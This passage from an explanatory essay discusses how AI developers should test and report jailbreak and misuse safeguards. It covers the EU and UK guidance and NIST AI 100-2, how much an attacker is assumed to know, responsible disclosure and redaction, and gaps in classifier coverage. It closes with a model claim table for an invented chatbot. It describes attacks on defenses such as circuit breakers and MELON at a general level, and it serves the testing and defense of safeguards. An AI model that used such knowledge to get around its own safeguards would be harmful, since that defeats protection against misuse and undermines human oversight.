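The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives more detail, but signing it is voluntary. Signatories commit to safety measures robust enough to withstand pressure such as jailbreaking and, with some exceptions, to independent outside evaluation. Signing offers companies a way to show compliance with the EU AI Act, which they must obey whether or not they sign.

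Two other official documents are only advisory. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) sets out five steps. A developer states what misuse the safeguards must prevent and by whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans further checks after release, and explains why these measures are enough. These steps are compatible with any of the four standards because the developer chooses what kind of evidence to use and justifies that choice.

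*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 100-2, mainly provides a shared vocabulary for attacks and defenses. It also reviews the broken image-classifier defenses and repeats the advice to test new ones with adaptive attacks. None of the four texts sets a maximum attack success rate.

### How much attackers should know and the public should see

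Most people reach the leading models through a company's servers. They can't see the weights or the filters' scores, and the company can close their accounts. Testing such a system against an attacker who knows everything about it may therefore make it look less secure than it is in practice. Schwinn and Geisler conceded something similar about their embedding attack on circuit breakers.

"Full knowledge" combines several things that testers can separate. An attacker may know how the defense is designed, have the model's weights, or see a filter's score after every attempt. Knowledge of the design is the most likely to spread, through published papers, former employees and patient experiments. It can also matter a lot, as the attacks on MELON showed. Narisetty and colleagues sensibly assume an attacker who knows the design, including the defense, and can adapt, but does not control the weights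 or the program that enforces the rules. A company can also test against an attacker who has the weights and scores, and report that result separately as a worst case.

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details of their defenses private. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) leaves out business secrets, preliminary analyses and information that could help attackers. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also omits details of current protections, but all full-time employees receive the full version. Details shared with so many people may leak, which is another reason to test defenses against attackers who know them.

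Publishing the type of defense, the rules of the test, the attackers' effort and the success rates seems safe. Publishing working prompts, harmful replies and exact filter thresholds is more dangerous, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness. FAR.AI followed roughly this division when it removed operational details from the public report. It gave the companies the full version before publication and offers it to governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers on request.

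Readers can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or hides a bad result. An independent tester with full access could tell them, but such testers face obstacles. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* include inconsistent reporting channels, confidentiality agreements that prevent publication, and unclear legal protection for people whose tests break a company's usage rules. Both have a stake in the matter, since Gleave leads FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, but this work is also how they know about the problems.

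### A model claim

Anyone claiming that a defense works should also state which traffic it covers. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (August 2026) reported that Anthropic's classifiers had not run on some contractor traffic for 11 months. Even a flawless test of the classifiers would not have provided any information about those conversations.

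Detection rates need similar care. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations for misuse. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labeled potentially harmful. Reporting both rates is good practice, but the 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so a jailbreak that neither detects isn't counted as a miss.

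The table sets out a complete claim for an invented chatbot. The last column shows where supporters of the four standards agree and disagree.

| Item | The claim | Shared or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Outsiders seek help with biological weapons through the public chat service. They know how the filters are designed but can't see the weights or the filters' scores. | All four need a stated threat model. They dispute how much the attacker should know. |
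| Coverage | The filters run on all customer traffic. They do not run on internal research traffic. | Shared |
| Attack budget | 40 paid experts spent 2,000 hours, and automated attacks cost another $50,000. | Disputed. A common test gives every system the same budget, a price standard reports the budget that was needed, and a design guarantee should hold at any budget. |
| Adaptation | The attackers saw every reply and could change their approach after each failure. | Disputed. Fixed tests leave this out to keep scores comparable. |
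| Result | The best single technique worked on 19 of 72 requests. At least one technique worked on 31. | Disputed. One side counts any break, and another counts only universal jailbreaks. |
| Judge | Two experts read every reply without knowing which attack produced it, and a third settled disagreements. | Shared, except that a design guarantee relies on a written policy instead |
| Refusal cost | The chatbot refuses 0.3% of harmless requests with the filters and 0.1% without them. | Shared in principle. For systems like CaMeL, the cost is unfinished tasks and extra computation. |
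| Independent access | An outside institute chose the attackers, saw the full design and keeps the logs. | Widely accepted, but companies and testers dispute how much to publish. |
| Date | The tests ran in September 2026 on version 3. The claim lapses when the model or the filters change. | Shared |
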